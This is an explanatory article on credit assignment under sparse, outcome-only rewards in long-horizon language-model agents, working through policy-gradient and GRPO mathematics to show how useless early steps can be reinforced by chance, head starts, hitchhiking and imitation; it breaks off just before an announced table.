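# Credit Assignment under Sparse Reward in Long-Horizon Agents: Useless Early Habits, and Process versus Outcome Rewards

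## What is credit assignment, and why is it hard when reward comes only at the end?

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each of an agent's actions contributed to the result. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defines the task as learning an action's influence over an outcome from a finite amount of experience. Pignatelli and colleagues trace the problem to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who observed in 1961 that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions" and asked how to divide the credit among them.

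Minsky was thinking of chess and checkers, where a player makes dozens of moves and the only definite feedback is the win or loss at the end. Developers who train language models as agents now face the same difficulty. An agent calls tools, reads the results and chooses what to do next, often for dozens of rounds, and its training often uses a single score for the whole attempt.

### A coding agent with twenty turns

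Suppose a coding agent has twenty turns to fix a bug. When it finishes, a single test runs, and the agent receives a reward of 1 if the test passes and 0 if it fails. It receives no other reward. On some attempts the agent starts by listing every file in the project, and on others it goes straight to the error message. The developer wants to know whether listing the files helps.

A step, or turn, is one action of the agent (a tool call with the reasoning before it) followed by the environment's reply. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the same unit in its study of 2,518 agent runs, dividing each step into a thought, an action and an observation. A complete attempt is a trajectory or rollout, and the number of steps in it is its horizon. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) instead reserves "horizon" for the number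 of steps a task requires, whichever system attempts it.

The state is the situation just before a step. For the coding agent, it includes the task description, everything the agent has read and written so far, and the current files on disk, including any it has not yet looked at. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which assigns a probability to each possible action in a given state. In a language-model agent, the policy is the model itself. If the agent starts half of its attempts by listing the files, its policy gives that action a probability of 0.5 in the opening state.

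Two expectations then make "contribution" precise. The value of a state, $V(s)$, is the expected final reward from that state if the current policy carries on. If the agent repairs this bug on half of its attempts, the opening state has a value of 0.5. The quantity $Q(s,a)$ is the same expectation with the next action fixed to $a$, after which the policy continues as usual. Their difference is the advantage:

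$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Suppose the agent succeeds on 51% of the attempts that open with a listing and on 49% of those that do not. If half the attempts open with a listing, $V$ is 0.50, so the listing has an advantage of +0.01 and skipping it has an advantage of −0.01. The effect of the step, $d$, is the difference between the two success rates, 0.02.

An action can be part of an optimal policy and still deserve no credit. Pignatelli and colleagues illustrate this with a small maze-like problem where only the first move affects the result. Every later move counts as optimal because no alternative would do better, but it contributes nothing. A training method can therefore find a policy that always succeeds without showing the developer which of its actions were necessary.

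The bug-repair test is an outcome reward because it depends only on the final result. A process reward scores an individual step, based on how the agent carried it out or how much progress it made. For example, the agent might earn a tenth of a point for opening the file that contains the bug. A person or a program has to decide which steps to reward, and that decision can be wrong. With an outcome reward, the developer needs only a test of the finished work, and the training algorithm divides the credit among the steps.

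### From one score to a change in the policy

Most of these algorithms descend from a formula called the policy gradient. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, start from the quantity that training should raise, the expected reward:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{\tau} p_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), $\tau$ for a trajectory, $p_\theta(\tau)$ for the probability that the agent produces it, and $R(\tau)$ for its reward. The probability of a trajectory is a long product. Each step contributes the probability that the policy picks action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, multiplied by the probability that the environment then replies as it does. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment's terms vanish from the gradient, because changing the model's weights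 does not change how a file system or a test suite responds to a given command. What remains is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\big[\, R(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \,\big]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $T$ the horizon. In words: let the agent attempt the task, note the final reward, and shift the weights so that every action in that attempt becomes more likely, in proportion to the reward. Each term in the sum points in the direction that makes one step's action more probable, and the same $R(\tau)$ multiplies all of them. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, a high-reward trajectory raises the probability of all the actions in it.

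In practice, developers subtract a baseline from the reward, ideally the value of the state. This makes the updates vary less without changing their average. The average stays the same because the probabilities of all the actions in a state must sum to one, so an equal push on every action has no net effect. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a baseline of 0.5, a success makes its actions more likely and a failure makes its actions less likely.

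An action cannot influence the past, so the algorithm can be refined to weight each step only by the rewards that arrive after it. This helps an agent that scores points along the way, but not the bug-repair agent, whose entire reward arrives after its twentieth and last turn. Turn 1 and turn 20 therefore still get the same weight.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its work on mathematical reasoning, gets its baseline by comparison. The agent makes several attempts at the same task, $G$ of them, and the score of attempt $i$ is

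$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu_G}{\sigma_G}$$

where $\mu_G$ is the mean reward of the group and $\sigma_G$ its standard deviation. Suppose the coding agent makes eight attempts and four succeed. The mean is 0.5. Every reward lies exactly 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. Each success scores $(1-0.5)/0.5 = +1$ and each failure scores $(0-0.5)/0.5 = -1$.

GRPO then gives that one number to everything the model wrote in the attempt. In a successful attempt, the turn that found the faulty line gets +1, but so do the turn that listed the files and a turn in which the agent edited the wrong function and had to undo the change. Rahman and colleagues found that agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs in which they had made a mistake. In a failed attempt, correct actions are penalized along with the mistakes. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of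 47 credit-assignment methods for language models, describes a case in which the agent makes a single wrong tool call at turn 3 and dozens of correct later actions receive the same penalty.

Dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of enlarging the scores on tasks where nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). If only one attempt in eight repairs the bug, every turn of that attempt gets about +2.65, while each turn of the seven failures gets about −0.38. A single lucky success therefore moves the policy more than any success in an evenly split group. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the group contributes no signal.

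GRPO can also take process rewards. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that the advantage at any point in the text is then the sum of the normalised rewards for the steps that follow, so different parts of one attempt can receive different scores. Not every developer uses GRPO for long tasks. The team behind the open model GLM-5.2 had to cut its very long attempts into pieces, which made averaging over a group awkward. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* describes the team's switch to an older algorithm that relies on a critic, a second model that learns to predict value. Using a critic is one of several ways to divide credit more finely than a uniform score, which is the simplest method. Zhang considers the uniform score a crude approximation that works tolerably on shorter trajectories.

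### Why small effects are hard to see

On average, the uniform score has the correct sign. In the example, an opening turn that lists the files belongs to a success 51% of the time and to a failure 49% of the time, so its average score over many evenly split groups is +0.02. But each individual score is +1 or −1, fifty times larger than the average it is used to estimate. *SpikeCredit* (2026), a paper on learning from sparse rewards, describes how many different step-by-step explanations fit the same final outcome, which makes useful behaviour hard to tell from coincidence.

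To estimate how many attempts it takes to distinguish an effect from chance, suppose the agent makes $n$ attempts, half with the listing and half without, and succeeds close to 50% of the time.

- A result of 0 or 1 with even odds has a variance of 0.25, so a success rate over $n/2$ attempts has a variance of $0.25/(n/2) = 0.5/n$.
- The difference between two such rates has twice that variance, $1/n$, and hence a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n}$.
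- For the effect $d$ to equal two standard errors, the usual rough threshold, $d = 2/\sqrt{n}$, which gives $n = 4/d^2$.

Detecting the effect of a step takes about 100 attempts, or about 13 groups of eight, if the step changes the success rate by 20 percentage points ($d = 0.2$), and about 10,000 attempts, or 1,250 groups, if it changes the rate by 2 points ($d = 0.02$). These attempts must all be on this bug or very similar ones.

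These figures are optimistic. A real effect of exactly two standard errors clears the threshold only about half the time, and detecting it four times in five takes roughly twice as many attempts. If the agent skips the listing on only one attempt in twenty, the comparison takes about five times as many attempts as it would with an even split, because so few of them show what happens without the listing.

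The opening turn is also the easiest to study. All attempts start from the same state, so at that point those that open with a listing differ from the rest only in that action. By turn 12, hardly any two attempts share a state. An agent may run the full test suite at turn 12 because it already has a promising repair, in which case the high success rate of those attempts is due to the repair, not the test run. Collecting more attempts doesn't fix this, because the attempts that run the tests already differed from the others before turn 12.

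The algorithm updates the policy after each batch, using the evidence in that batch, instead of waiting for 10,000 attempts. When differences in reward after a step are mostly due to chance, the update changes that step's probability mostly by chance too.

### What happens as tasks get longer

Longer tasks usually make each $d$ smaller, because success depends on more steps and each contributes less. Suppose choosing well raises the success rate by 40 percentage points in total. If two steps contribute equally, each has a $d$ of 0.2 and needs 100 attempts. With twenty steps, each has a $d$ of 0.02 and needs 10,000, so ten times as many steps require a hundred times as many attempts.

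The equal split is an assumption, and plenty of long tasks break it. A repair may depend on whether the agent edits the right file, and that decision has a large effect no matter how many routine turns surround it. Still, the general tendency for each action to matter less in longer tasks seems well supported. Pignatelli and colleagues remark that as environments approach the complexity of real tasks, an agent's actions affect "an increasingly vanishing part of the outcome". Zhang estimates, from a scaling argument rather than a measurement, that with 100 turns and a pass-or-fail reward, the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly 100 times worse than in single-turn reasoning. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,547 papers on long-horizon agents and found that, in both training and evaluation, a single verdict on the result becomes less informative as the horizon grows.

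Reasoning models, which write one long answer without tool calls, produce shorter trajectories than agents do. Zhang puts their output at about 500 tokens (word fragments) for school-level arithmetic problems and 30,000 or more for hard competition mathematics. DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens on the AIME 2025 competition. For agents, the survey gives 10 to more than 100 turns and 100,000 to a million tokens, with one software-repair set-up averaging about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

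Measurements from autumn 2026 mostly show similar turn counts and somewhat lower token counts. *Interlock* (2026) reports a mean of 27.6 turns, 42.1 tool calls and about 84,000 tokens over more than 32,000 completed attempts, with one attempt in twenty going past 51 turns. That is about 3,000 tokens per turn, so a developer who knew which turn had mattered would still have to search a long passage for the decision. Rahman and colleagues found averages of 28 steps on SWE-bench (repairing real software projects), 33 on TerminalBench (working in a command-line terminal) and 10 on BixBench (biological data analysis), with the longest runs reaching 200.

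The number of turns in a trajectory varies widely. Of the 859,176 agent trajectories that *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes, 17% have a single turn and 31% have between 21 and 100. The number depends on the agent as well as the task. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) compared Nemotron-3 models on SWE-bench and found a median of 39 to 42 turns for the 30-billion-parameter model and 70 to 74 for the 550-billion-parameter model. Removing the planning component from the software around the models lowered the smaller model's median to 5 turns and raised the larger model's to 108. The Chinese company Moonshot reported that its Kimi K2.6 model made more than 4,000 tool calls over twelve hours in a single coding run.

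Whatever the length, a pass-or-fail test yields at most one bit of information about the whole attempt.

### Sparse, delayed and noisy reward

Reward that comes only at the end is often called sparse, delayed, or both. The two terms describe different difficulties with different solutions, so Pignatelli and colleagues rightly object to writers' tendency to use them interchangeably.

Reward is sparse when it is zero at almost every step, delayed when it arrives some time after the action that earned it, and noisy when the same action in the same state can earn different rewards. Each can occur without the others. A heating controller may get a temperature reading every minute that reflects a setting from half an hour earlier, so its reward is delayed but not sparse. Someone guessing a four-digit code learns immediately whether each guess is right, but almost every guess is wrong, so the reward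 is sparse but not delayed. A player who picks one of two loaded dice and scores the number rolled gets a reward immediately after every throw, so the reward is noisy but neither sparse nor delayed.

The bug-repair agent faces all three problems. Its reward is sparse because one score covers twenty turns, and delayed because that score comes nineteen turns after a good decision at turn 1. The reward is noisy if the test sometimes fails on correct code, but it is noisy even with a perfect test. The policy also chooses its later actions by chance, so two attempts with the same opening can end differently. When judging the decision at turn 1, the variation caused by those nineteen later choices is all noise. The $4/d^2$ calculation measures this scatter.

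Repeating the attempt averages out noise but does not shorten the delay between an action and its reward. Pignatelli and colleagues say most methods use closeness in time as a guide to responsibility. When reward is delayed, these methods reinforce the actions just before it, even if a much earlier action earned it. The standard illustration is a task in which the agent must pick up a key long before it reaches the door that the key opens. GRPO avoids this particular error by giving every turn the same credit, but this means it also credits turns that did not help. When reward is very sparse, the agent may never reach a success from which to learn. This is an exploration problem, and no way of dividing credit can solve it while every attempt scores zero.

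Pignatelli and colleagues also give a stricter, information-based definition of sparsity, under which an environment is sparse if, for some small number $\varepsilon$,

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[ D_{KL}\big( P(Z \mid s,a) \,\|\, P(Z \mid s) \big) \right] \le \varepsilon$$

Here $Z$ is the total reward still to come, and $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. The formula compares the forecast of the reward before and after one learns which action the agent chose. If even the most informative policy leaves the two forecasts nearly the same, actions have little visible influence. By this definition, heavy randomness in the environment is itself a cause of sparsity, so noise and sparsity overlap more than in everyday usage. Learning that the coding agent opened with a listing moves the forecast of success from 50% to 51%,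 a divergence of about 0.0003 bits. A step with a $d$ of 0.2 moves the forecast from 50% to 60%, a divergence of about 0.03 bits. This is a hundred times as large, the same as the ratio of 10,000 attempts to 100.

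## How can a step that does nothing for the result be reinforced?

Averaged over enough attempts, the policy gradient leaves a useless step alone. Suppose the coding agent can either list the files or skip the listing, and its chance of repairing the bug is the same number $q$ in both cases. Since $\pi \nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi$, the expected update from this choice is

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, q\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = q\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = q\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

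The last step follows because the probabilities always add up to one, which is also why subtracting a baseline does not change the average update. The result holds even though GRPO gives all twenty turns the same score, because attempts with the listing score the same as attempts without it when averaged over everything that can happen afterwards.

A slightly more general formula helps with the rest. Give each action $a$ a number $z_a$, its logit, and let the softmax function turn the logits into probabilities: $\pi(a) = e^{z_a} / \sum_b e^{z_b}$. The derivative of $\log \pi(b)$ with respect to $z_a$ is $1 - \pi(a)$ if $b$ is $a$ itself, and $-\pi(a)$ otherwise. Averaging over the policy's own choices gives the expected change in a logit:

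$$\Delta z_a = \eta\, \pi(a \mid s)\, A(s,a)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Each logit moves by the action's probability times its advantage, so an action with no advantage keeps its logit.

A useless step can still become more common if any condition of this argument fails. The argument is about an average, but each update uses only a handful of attempts. It treats the step as a separate choice within one state, but a real agent may choose it together with something useful, or mostly in states that lead to success anyway. It also assumes that the attempts come from the policy being trained.

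### Chance

Suppose that in a group of eight attempts at the bug, four succeed, and four of the eight opened with a listing. If the listing has no effect, all 70 ways of distributing four listings over eight attempts are equally likely. As before, each success scores +1 and each failure −1.

| Successes among the four listing attempts | Arrangements | Sum of their scores | Push on listing |
|---|---|---|---|
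| 4 | 1 | +4 | up |
| 3 | 16 | +2 | up |
| 2 | 36 | 0 | none |
| 1 | 16 | −2 | down |
| 0 | 1 | −4 | down |

So training makes the listing more likely in 17 arrangements, less likely in 17 and neither in 36, which means that the frequency of a step that does nothing changes in nearly half of such groups. When the update is averaged over the eight attempts, the root-mean-square change in the log-odds of listing is about 0.19 times the learning rate. If listing really raised the success rate by 2 percentage points, the average change would be about 0.01 times the learning rate.

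The next group starts from the shifted policy, so the pushes accumulate into a random walk. They average out over many training runs, but a developer usually has only one, and in that run the step can become much more common or much rarer than it was at the start. Biologists call this genetic drift. In a small population, a gene variant that doesn't affect survival can still spread because its carriers happen to leave more offspring. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) applies the analogy to GRPO, treating the group of attempts as the small population. The fluctuations shrink with group size $G$ as $1/\sqrt{G}$, so quadrupling the group size halves them.

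In their analysis, the sampling noise for an option of probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)/G$, which is largest at $p = 0.5$ and vanishes at 0 and 1, so the walk slows down near both ends. If all eight attempts in a group list the files, the pushes on listing cancel exactly because the scores sum to zero. All eight attempts make the same choice in 1 of 128 groups when the agent lists half the time, but in 85% of groups when it lists 98% of the time. The softmax slows the walk further, since a small change in log-odds moves the probability by $p(1-p)$ times as much. That is a quarter of the change at 50%, but only about a fiftieth at 98%. A step that has drifted to 98% can therefore stay there for a long time even though nothing rewards it.

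How much drift matters relative to real effects depends on the learning rate. Fabbricatore and Palyulin (2022), in *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning*, worked this out for an agent with two actions. They used the natural policy gradient, a variant that measures the size of an update by the change in the policy's probabilities instead of its weights. If $x$ is the probability of action 1 and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the average rewards, the main terms are

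$$\text{selection} = \alpha\, x(1-x)(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \text{variance of drift} = \alpha^2\, x(1-x)\, d_1$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $d_1$ grows with the noise in the reward. When the rewards are equal, the selection term is zero and the drift remains. Fabbricatore and Palyulin set these terms beside an equation of the geneticist Motoo Kimura, in which drift has the variance $x(1-x)/N$ for a population of size $N$. Matching the two gives $N = 1/(\alpha^2 d_1)$, so halving the learning rate is like quadrupling the population. Cutting it to a tenth slows selection tenfold and drift a hundredfold. A small learning rate thus protects against useless habits that arise by chance, at the price of slower learning. Their equation also has a weaker term, likewise proportional to $\alpha^2$, that pulls the policy back towards an even mix of the two actions.

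An unreliable test shifts the balance the other way. Rad and colleagues summarise a test by $J$, the rate at which it passes correct work minus the rate at which it passes incorrect work. A test that passes 70% of good repairs and 20% of bad ones has $J = 0.5$. Such a test halves the difference in average reward between good and bad actions but leaves the sampling noise roughly unchanged. At $J = 0$, as with a random reward, every step is neutral in their model and only drift remains.

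### A head start

Drift has no preferred direction, but plain policy-gradient training can also favour a useless step systematically if the agent already uses it often. Suppose the agent's opening settles how the whole attempt will go, and a single softmax picks among three openings:

- list the files and then repair the bug, with probability 0.3;
- repair the bug directly, with probability 0.1;
- follow a hopeless plan, with probability 0.6.

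Both ways of repairing the bug always succeed, so the listing contributes nothing. The average reward is 0.4, which gives both good openings an advantage of +0.6 and the hopeless plan −0.4. Multiplying each advantage by the opening's probability gives logit changes of +0.18 for the repair with a listing, +0.06 for the direct repair and −0.24 for the hopeless plan. With a learning rate of 1, the probabilities become about 0.38, 0.11 and 0.50. Both good openings have become more likely, but the repair with a listing is now about 3.4 times as likely as the direct repair, up from 3 times.

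This is consistent with the zero-gradient argument, which compares listing only with not listing. Here the agent chooses among three openings at once, so each good opening gets credit for doing better than the hopeless plan, in proportion to how often the agent tries it. If the agent instead made two separate decisions, first between a repair and the hopeless plan and then between listing and not listing, neither option in the second decision would have an advantage, and the listing would stay at 75% of repairs. A language model writes its actions word by word, so it makes many small choices, some of which resemble the three-way softmax and some the separate decision. This makes the size of the head-start effect in real agents hard to derive from the formula.

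For two equally good options with probabilities $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ and a shared advantage $A$, subtracting one logit change from the other gives

$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2} = \eta\, A\,(\pi_1 - \pi_2)$$

As long as the agent still fails sometimes, $A$ is positive and the more common option pulls further ahead. The research group Geodesic uses this to prove that the ratio between two equally good actions strictly increases whenever one of them starts out more likely. Rad and colleagues reach the same conclusion for GRPO and derive the long-run outcome. Let $y_i$ be the share of successes that use way $i$. In their equations this share grows only if it exceeds $\sum_j y_j^2$, the chance that two randomly drawn successes used the same way. In the example the shares are 0.75 and 0.25 and the threshold is 0.625, so the direct repair's share of successes falls from the start, even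 while its overall probability is still rising. In the limit, every success uses the way that was most common at the start. Among failing approaches the effect is reversed, so the most common one loses probability fastest and the failures spread out evenly.

A training run of ordinary length may well stop with both ways still in use, because the leading way takes over slowly once the agent nearly always succeeds. With a reliable test, the rate of takeover contains the factor $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is now the probability of failure. This factor is 0.5 when the agent fails half the time, but only about 0.1 when it fails 1% of the time, because there is then little advantage left to assign.

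The head start also depends on the update rule. It arises with the ordinary softmax gradient, but not with every form of reward-based learning. Rad and colleagues also analyse a version that penalises each new policy for its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the previous one. In that version, one factor of probability drops out of the update, so two equally good ways grow at the same relative rate and the ratio in the example stays at 3. This penalty differs from the one often included in GRPO, which penalises distance from the model's starting point.

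Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* that an agent with no initial preference between styles never acquires one under exact gradients. They study a simple classifier that can express the same answer in several styles, just as "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" all answer "What is 2 + 2?" The reward depends only on correctness. Two styles with the same probability and the same reward receive identical updates, so their probabilities stay equal throughout training.

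This agrees with the head-start formula, whose right-hand side is zero when $\pi_1 = \pi_2$. But the balance is unstable. An exact gradient sums the contributions of all possible actions, whereas real training samples only a few. Liang and colleagues show that a single rewarded sample can break the tie. With two styles, the one the model happened to use gains and the other loses by the same amount. These changes average to zero but have nonzero variance, which averaging $K$ samples divides by $K$ without removing. Once the tie is broken, the policy is slightly more likely to use one style, the theorem no longer applies, and later updates can enlarge the difference.

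Chance can therefore give one action a small lead, which the gradient then amplifies. Geodesic simulated this by starting runs with two equally rewarded actions at the same probability. Exact gradients would have kept the probabilities equal, but with sampling, some runs moved towards one action and some towards the other. The runs spread more widely when the groups were smaller and the learning rate higher.

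If a worse action starts out likely enough, it can be reinforced faster than a better one for a while. Suppose the listing wastes a turn and lowers the success of that opening to 90%, while the direct repair still always works. The average reward is now 0.37, and the advantages are +0.53 and +0.63. Multiplied by the openings' probabilities, 0.3 and 0.1, they move the logits by +0.159 and +0.063, so the worse opening's logit still grows faster. In Geodesic's model this lead is temporary, because continued training with exact gradients eventually converges on the action with the highest reward, but training does not correct a lead between equally good actions.

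Geodesic warns that its toy models don't prove that language models behave this way. Real training runs provide some evidence that the toy models include the right factors. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using the checkpoint before reinforcement learning to forecast how behaviours would change during it. How common a behaviour was at that checkpoint helped predict the change, and adding the behaviour's selective advantage under the reward improved the forecasts. A related equation, in which reward rises in proportion to its spread within a group, predicted the gains in individual reward components across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79, after the Beam team fitted its one constant on a single run. However, those components targeted behaviours that the developers wanted to change, so the good forecasts only indirectly support what the same theory implies about steps that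 earn nothing.

### Keeping company with a useful step

A useless step can also become more frequent because it tends to occur in successful attempts. To see how fast, start from the replicator equation, which biologists use for competing types in a population. Each trajectory grows or shrinks according to how its reward compares with the average:

$$\frac{dp(\tau)}{dt} = p(\tau)\,\big(R(\tau) - V\big)$$

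Here $V$ is the overall success rate. Let $I$ be the share of trajectories that contain the step, $C$ the success rate of those trajectories and $D$ the success rate of the rest. Summing the equation over all trajectories with the step gives

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = I\,C - I\,V = I\,(C - V)$$

The overall rate is the mixture $V = IC + (1-I)D$, so $C - V = (1-I)(C-D)$, and therefore

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = I\,(1-I)\,(C-D)$$

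Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PRIOR*, derive this form for tool use, with $I$ as the share of attempts that call at least one tool, to explain why agents in their experiments kept or stopped using tools. They obtain the replicator equation from an idealised update on whole trajectories, which they note is not exactly GRPO. The equation contains only the difference in success between attempts that include the step and attempts that don't, with no term for what the step causes.

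Suppose that the coding agent begins half of its attempts by reading the error message. Those attempts succeed 60% of the time, and the others succeed 40% of the time. The agent then lists the files in 80% of the attempts that began with the error message and in 20% of the others, but listing them has no effect on whether the attempt succeeds.

- Half of all attempts contain a listing, so $I = 0.5$.
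- Of the attempts with a listing, four in five had read the error message, so $C = 0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.56$.
- Of the attempts without one, only one in five had, so $D = 0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.44$.

The listing becomes more frequent at the rate $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.12 = 0.03$. All of this growth comes from reading the error message, which becomes more frequent at the rate $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.05$. Attempts that include reading the message are 60 percentage points more likely to contain a listing, so the listing's frequency grows at the rate $0.6 \times 0.05 = 0.03$.

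The zero-gradient result still holds here, because the probability of listing does not change within each state. After reading the error message, the agent lists the files 80% of the time, both before and after the update. The update changes how often the agent reaches that state. If training continues until the agent always reads the error message, listing will have risen from 50% to 80% of attempts without any net reinforcement of its own. Geneticists call the equivalent process hitchhiking, in which a neutral gene variant spreads because it sits close to a useful one on the chromosome.

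The link is even tighter if the agent habitually types both commands on one line. Reading the error message and listing the files are then a single action with a single advantage. No attempt includes one without the other, and the listing receives as much credit as the reading.

Training on other tasks can also reinforce a useless step, because a neural network uses the same weights for all of them. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives replicator-like equations for language models, with an added factor for how strongly an update on one trajectory affects another. In these equations, a correct but less general strategy can become less likely even though it solves its task, as the model shifts to strategies that are also reinforced by updates on other tasks. A useless step that is part of a widely applicable strategy would presumably spread with it, even to tasks where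 the agent had never used that step.

$C - D$ can also be negative for a useful step. An agent may call a debugger mainly when it is stuck. Attempts with the debugger then fail more often than attempts without it, even if the debugger rescues some of them, and the share of attempts with the debugger falls. That share may fall only because the agent gets stuck less often, even if training does not discourage using the debugger when it is stuck. Hu and colleagues caution that success among attempts with tools is descriptive, since different agents choose to use tools on different questions. In their equations, $C$ can keep improving while $I$ declines, as long as attempts without tools do even better.

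A developer who watches a step become more common during training therefore can't tell from the trend whether the step helps. It might only accompany other steps that help, or it might have helped earlier in training but no longer does. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that aims to measure the separate training pressures behind such changes. The framework is more useful than the single number $C - D$ if it can separate the pressure on a trait from the pressure on whatever accompanies it.

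### Copying successful attempts

Many developers also discard failed attempts and train a model to imitate the successful ones. This resembles the policy gradient with rewards of 0 and 1. The first update is the same if the attempts were freshly sampled from the model being trained, because both methods raise the log-probability of every action in a successful attempt and failures contribute nothing. The updates differ when the attempts come from another model.

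Suppose a large model makes equal numbers of attempts at easy and hard tasks. It succeeds on 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. It lists the files on 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, and within each kind of task the listing has no effect. The share of listings among its pooled successes is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2}{0.9 + 0.3} = \frac{0.78}{1.2} = 0.65$$

compared with 0.5 among all its attempts. Easy tasks supply three quarters of the successes, and the habits that go with easy tasks come along. A smaller model that can't tell in advance which tasks are easy will learn to list the files 65% of the time on both kinds. Of the 65%, 15 points come purely from discarding the failures.

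This depends on the smaller model being unable to tell the tasks apart. A model that could tell them apart perfectly would copy the 80% and 20% rates, and the filter would add nothing. Real models are probably in between, because a bug's difficulty is only partly visible from its description.

The on-policy gradient, which uses attempts from the model in training, does not have this bias. It compares each choice with the rate at which the current policy makes that choice in that situation. For the large model training on its own attempts, the expected push on listing is

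$$0.9 \times (0.8 - 0.8) + 0.3 \times (0.2 - 0.2) = 0$$

Easy tasks still carry three times the weight of hard ones, but both weights are multiplied by zero. If the imitating model has a single listing rate $r$, then $r$ replaces the second number in each bracket, and the push disappears only at $r = 0.65$.

The same bias can enter reinforcement learning when the attempts come from an altered policy. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a method that does this on purpose, to show the model more varied successes. If $q$ is the policy that produced the attempts and $\pi$ the one in training, then

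$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim q}\big[R(\tau)\, \nabla \log \pi(\tau)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\!\left[\frac{q(\tau)}{\pi(\tau)}\, R(\tau)\, \nabla \log \pi(\tau)\right]$$

Without a correction, training effectively multiplies the reward of each attempt by $q/\pi$. If $q$ opens with a listing 80% of the time and $\pi$ 50%, and the two behave alike afterwards, a success with the listing counts 1.6 times and a success without it 0.4 times. The listing then appears to help, even though attempts succeed equally often with and without it. Subtracting the average success rate as a baseline would cancel this effect, because the listing does not change that average. But in general a baseline adds no bias only when the attempts come from $\pi$.

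Copying a teacher's neutral preferences can also do harm. Liang and colleagues prove that imitation moves their classifier towards its teacher's preferred style, even if style does not affect the reward and every demonstration is correct. In one numerical example, they took a classifier that made no errors on two tasks and trained it to imitate a teacher with a strong stylistic preference in one of the two answer classes. Errors rose to about 13% on the old task and 19% on the new one, because learning the style preference also changed which answers the classifier chose. Errors fell below 2% only after much longer training. When they trained the same classifier with exact reward gradients instead, it made no errors at any point.

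## Why do habits form in the early steps, and why do they stay?

An early step can also become a habit because it helps for a while. Suppose that early in training the coding agent tends to overlook the file name in the error message, and that listing the files makes it more likely to open the right one. The listing then has a positive advantage, and training correctly reinforces it. Later the agent learns to take the file name from the error message, so the listing no longer helps, but by then almost every attempt begins with it.

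The advantage of an early step depends on everything the agent does afterwards. In a twenty-turn attempt, for example, the value of listing the files first depends on how the current policy handles the other nineteen turns, and training keeps changing that policy. An early step can therefore earn credit by making up for a weakness that later training removes. Later steps are less exposed to this problem, and the value of the last edit before the test depends only on the test.

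### A two-step model

Take an agent whose attempts have only two steps. It opens with an early step E (the listing) with probability $e$. It then takes the useful step U (opening the right file) with probability $u_1$ if it began with E and $u_0$ if it did not. It succeeds exactly when it takes U, so its success rate is $J = e\,u_1 + (1-e)\,u_0$. If each of the three probabilities has its own logit, the gradients are

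$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_E} = e(1-e)(u_1-u_0), \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial z_1} = e\,u_1(1-u_1), \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial z_0} = (1-e)\,u_0(1-u_0)$$

Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, give the general form of the gradient, which multiplies the earlier product of probability and advantage by how often the agent visits the state. Every attempt visits the opening state, but only a share $e$ of attempts visits the state after E, and the remaining $1-e$ visits the state without it.

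With $e = 0.5$, $u_1 = 0.6$ and $u_0 = 0.2$, the gradients are 0.10 for E, 0.12 for U after E, and 0.08 for U without E. Training makes E more common and improves U both with and without E. But as E becomes more common, the agent gets less practice without it. At $e = 0.9$, with $u_1$ and $u_0$ unchanged, the gradients for U are 0.216 after E and 0.016 without it, so the agent learns U 13.5 times more slowly without E.

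A factor of 9 in that ratio comes from the visits. The remaining factor of 1.5 comes from the terms $u(1-u)$, which are small when the agent seldom takes U. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) found the same term in a simple choice problem and traced it to the agent generating its own training data. The agent has to happen on the right action before it can learn from it. A model that learns from labelled answers has $1-u$ instead, so it learns fastest when it is least likely to give the right answer.

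The table shows the model's results with exact gradients and a learning rate of 0.1. The last column is for an agent that cannot choose E.

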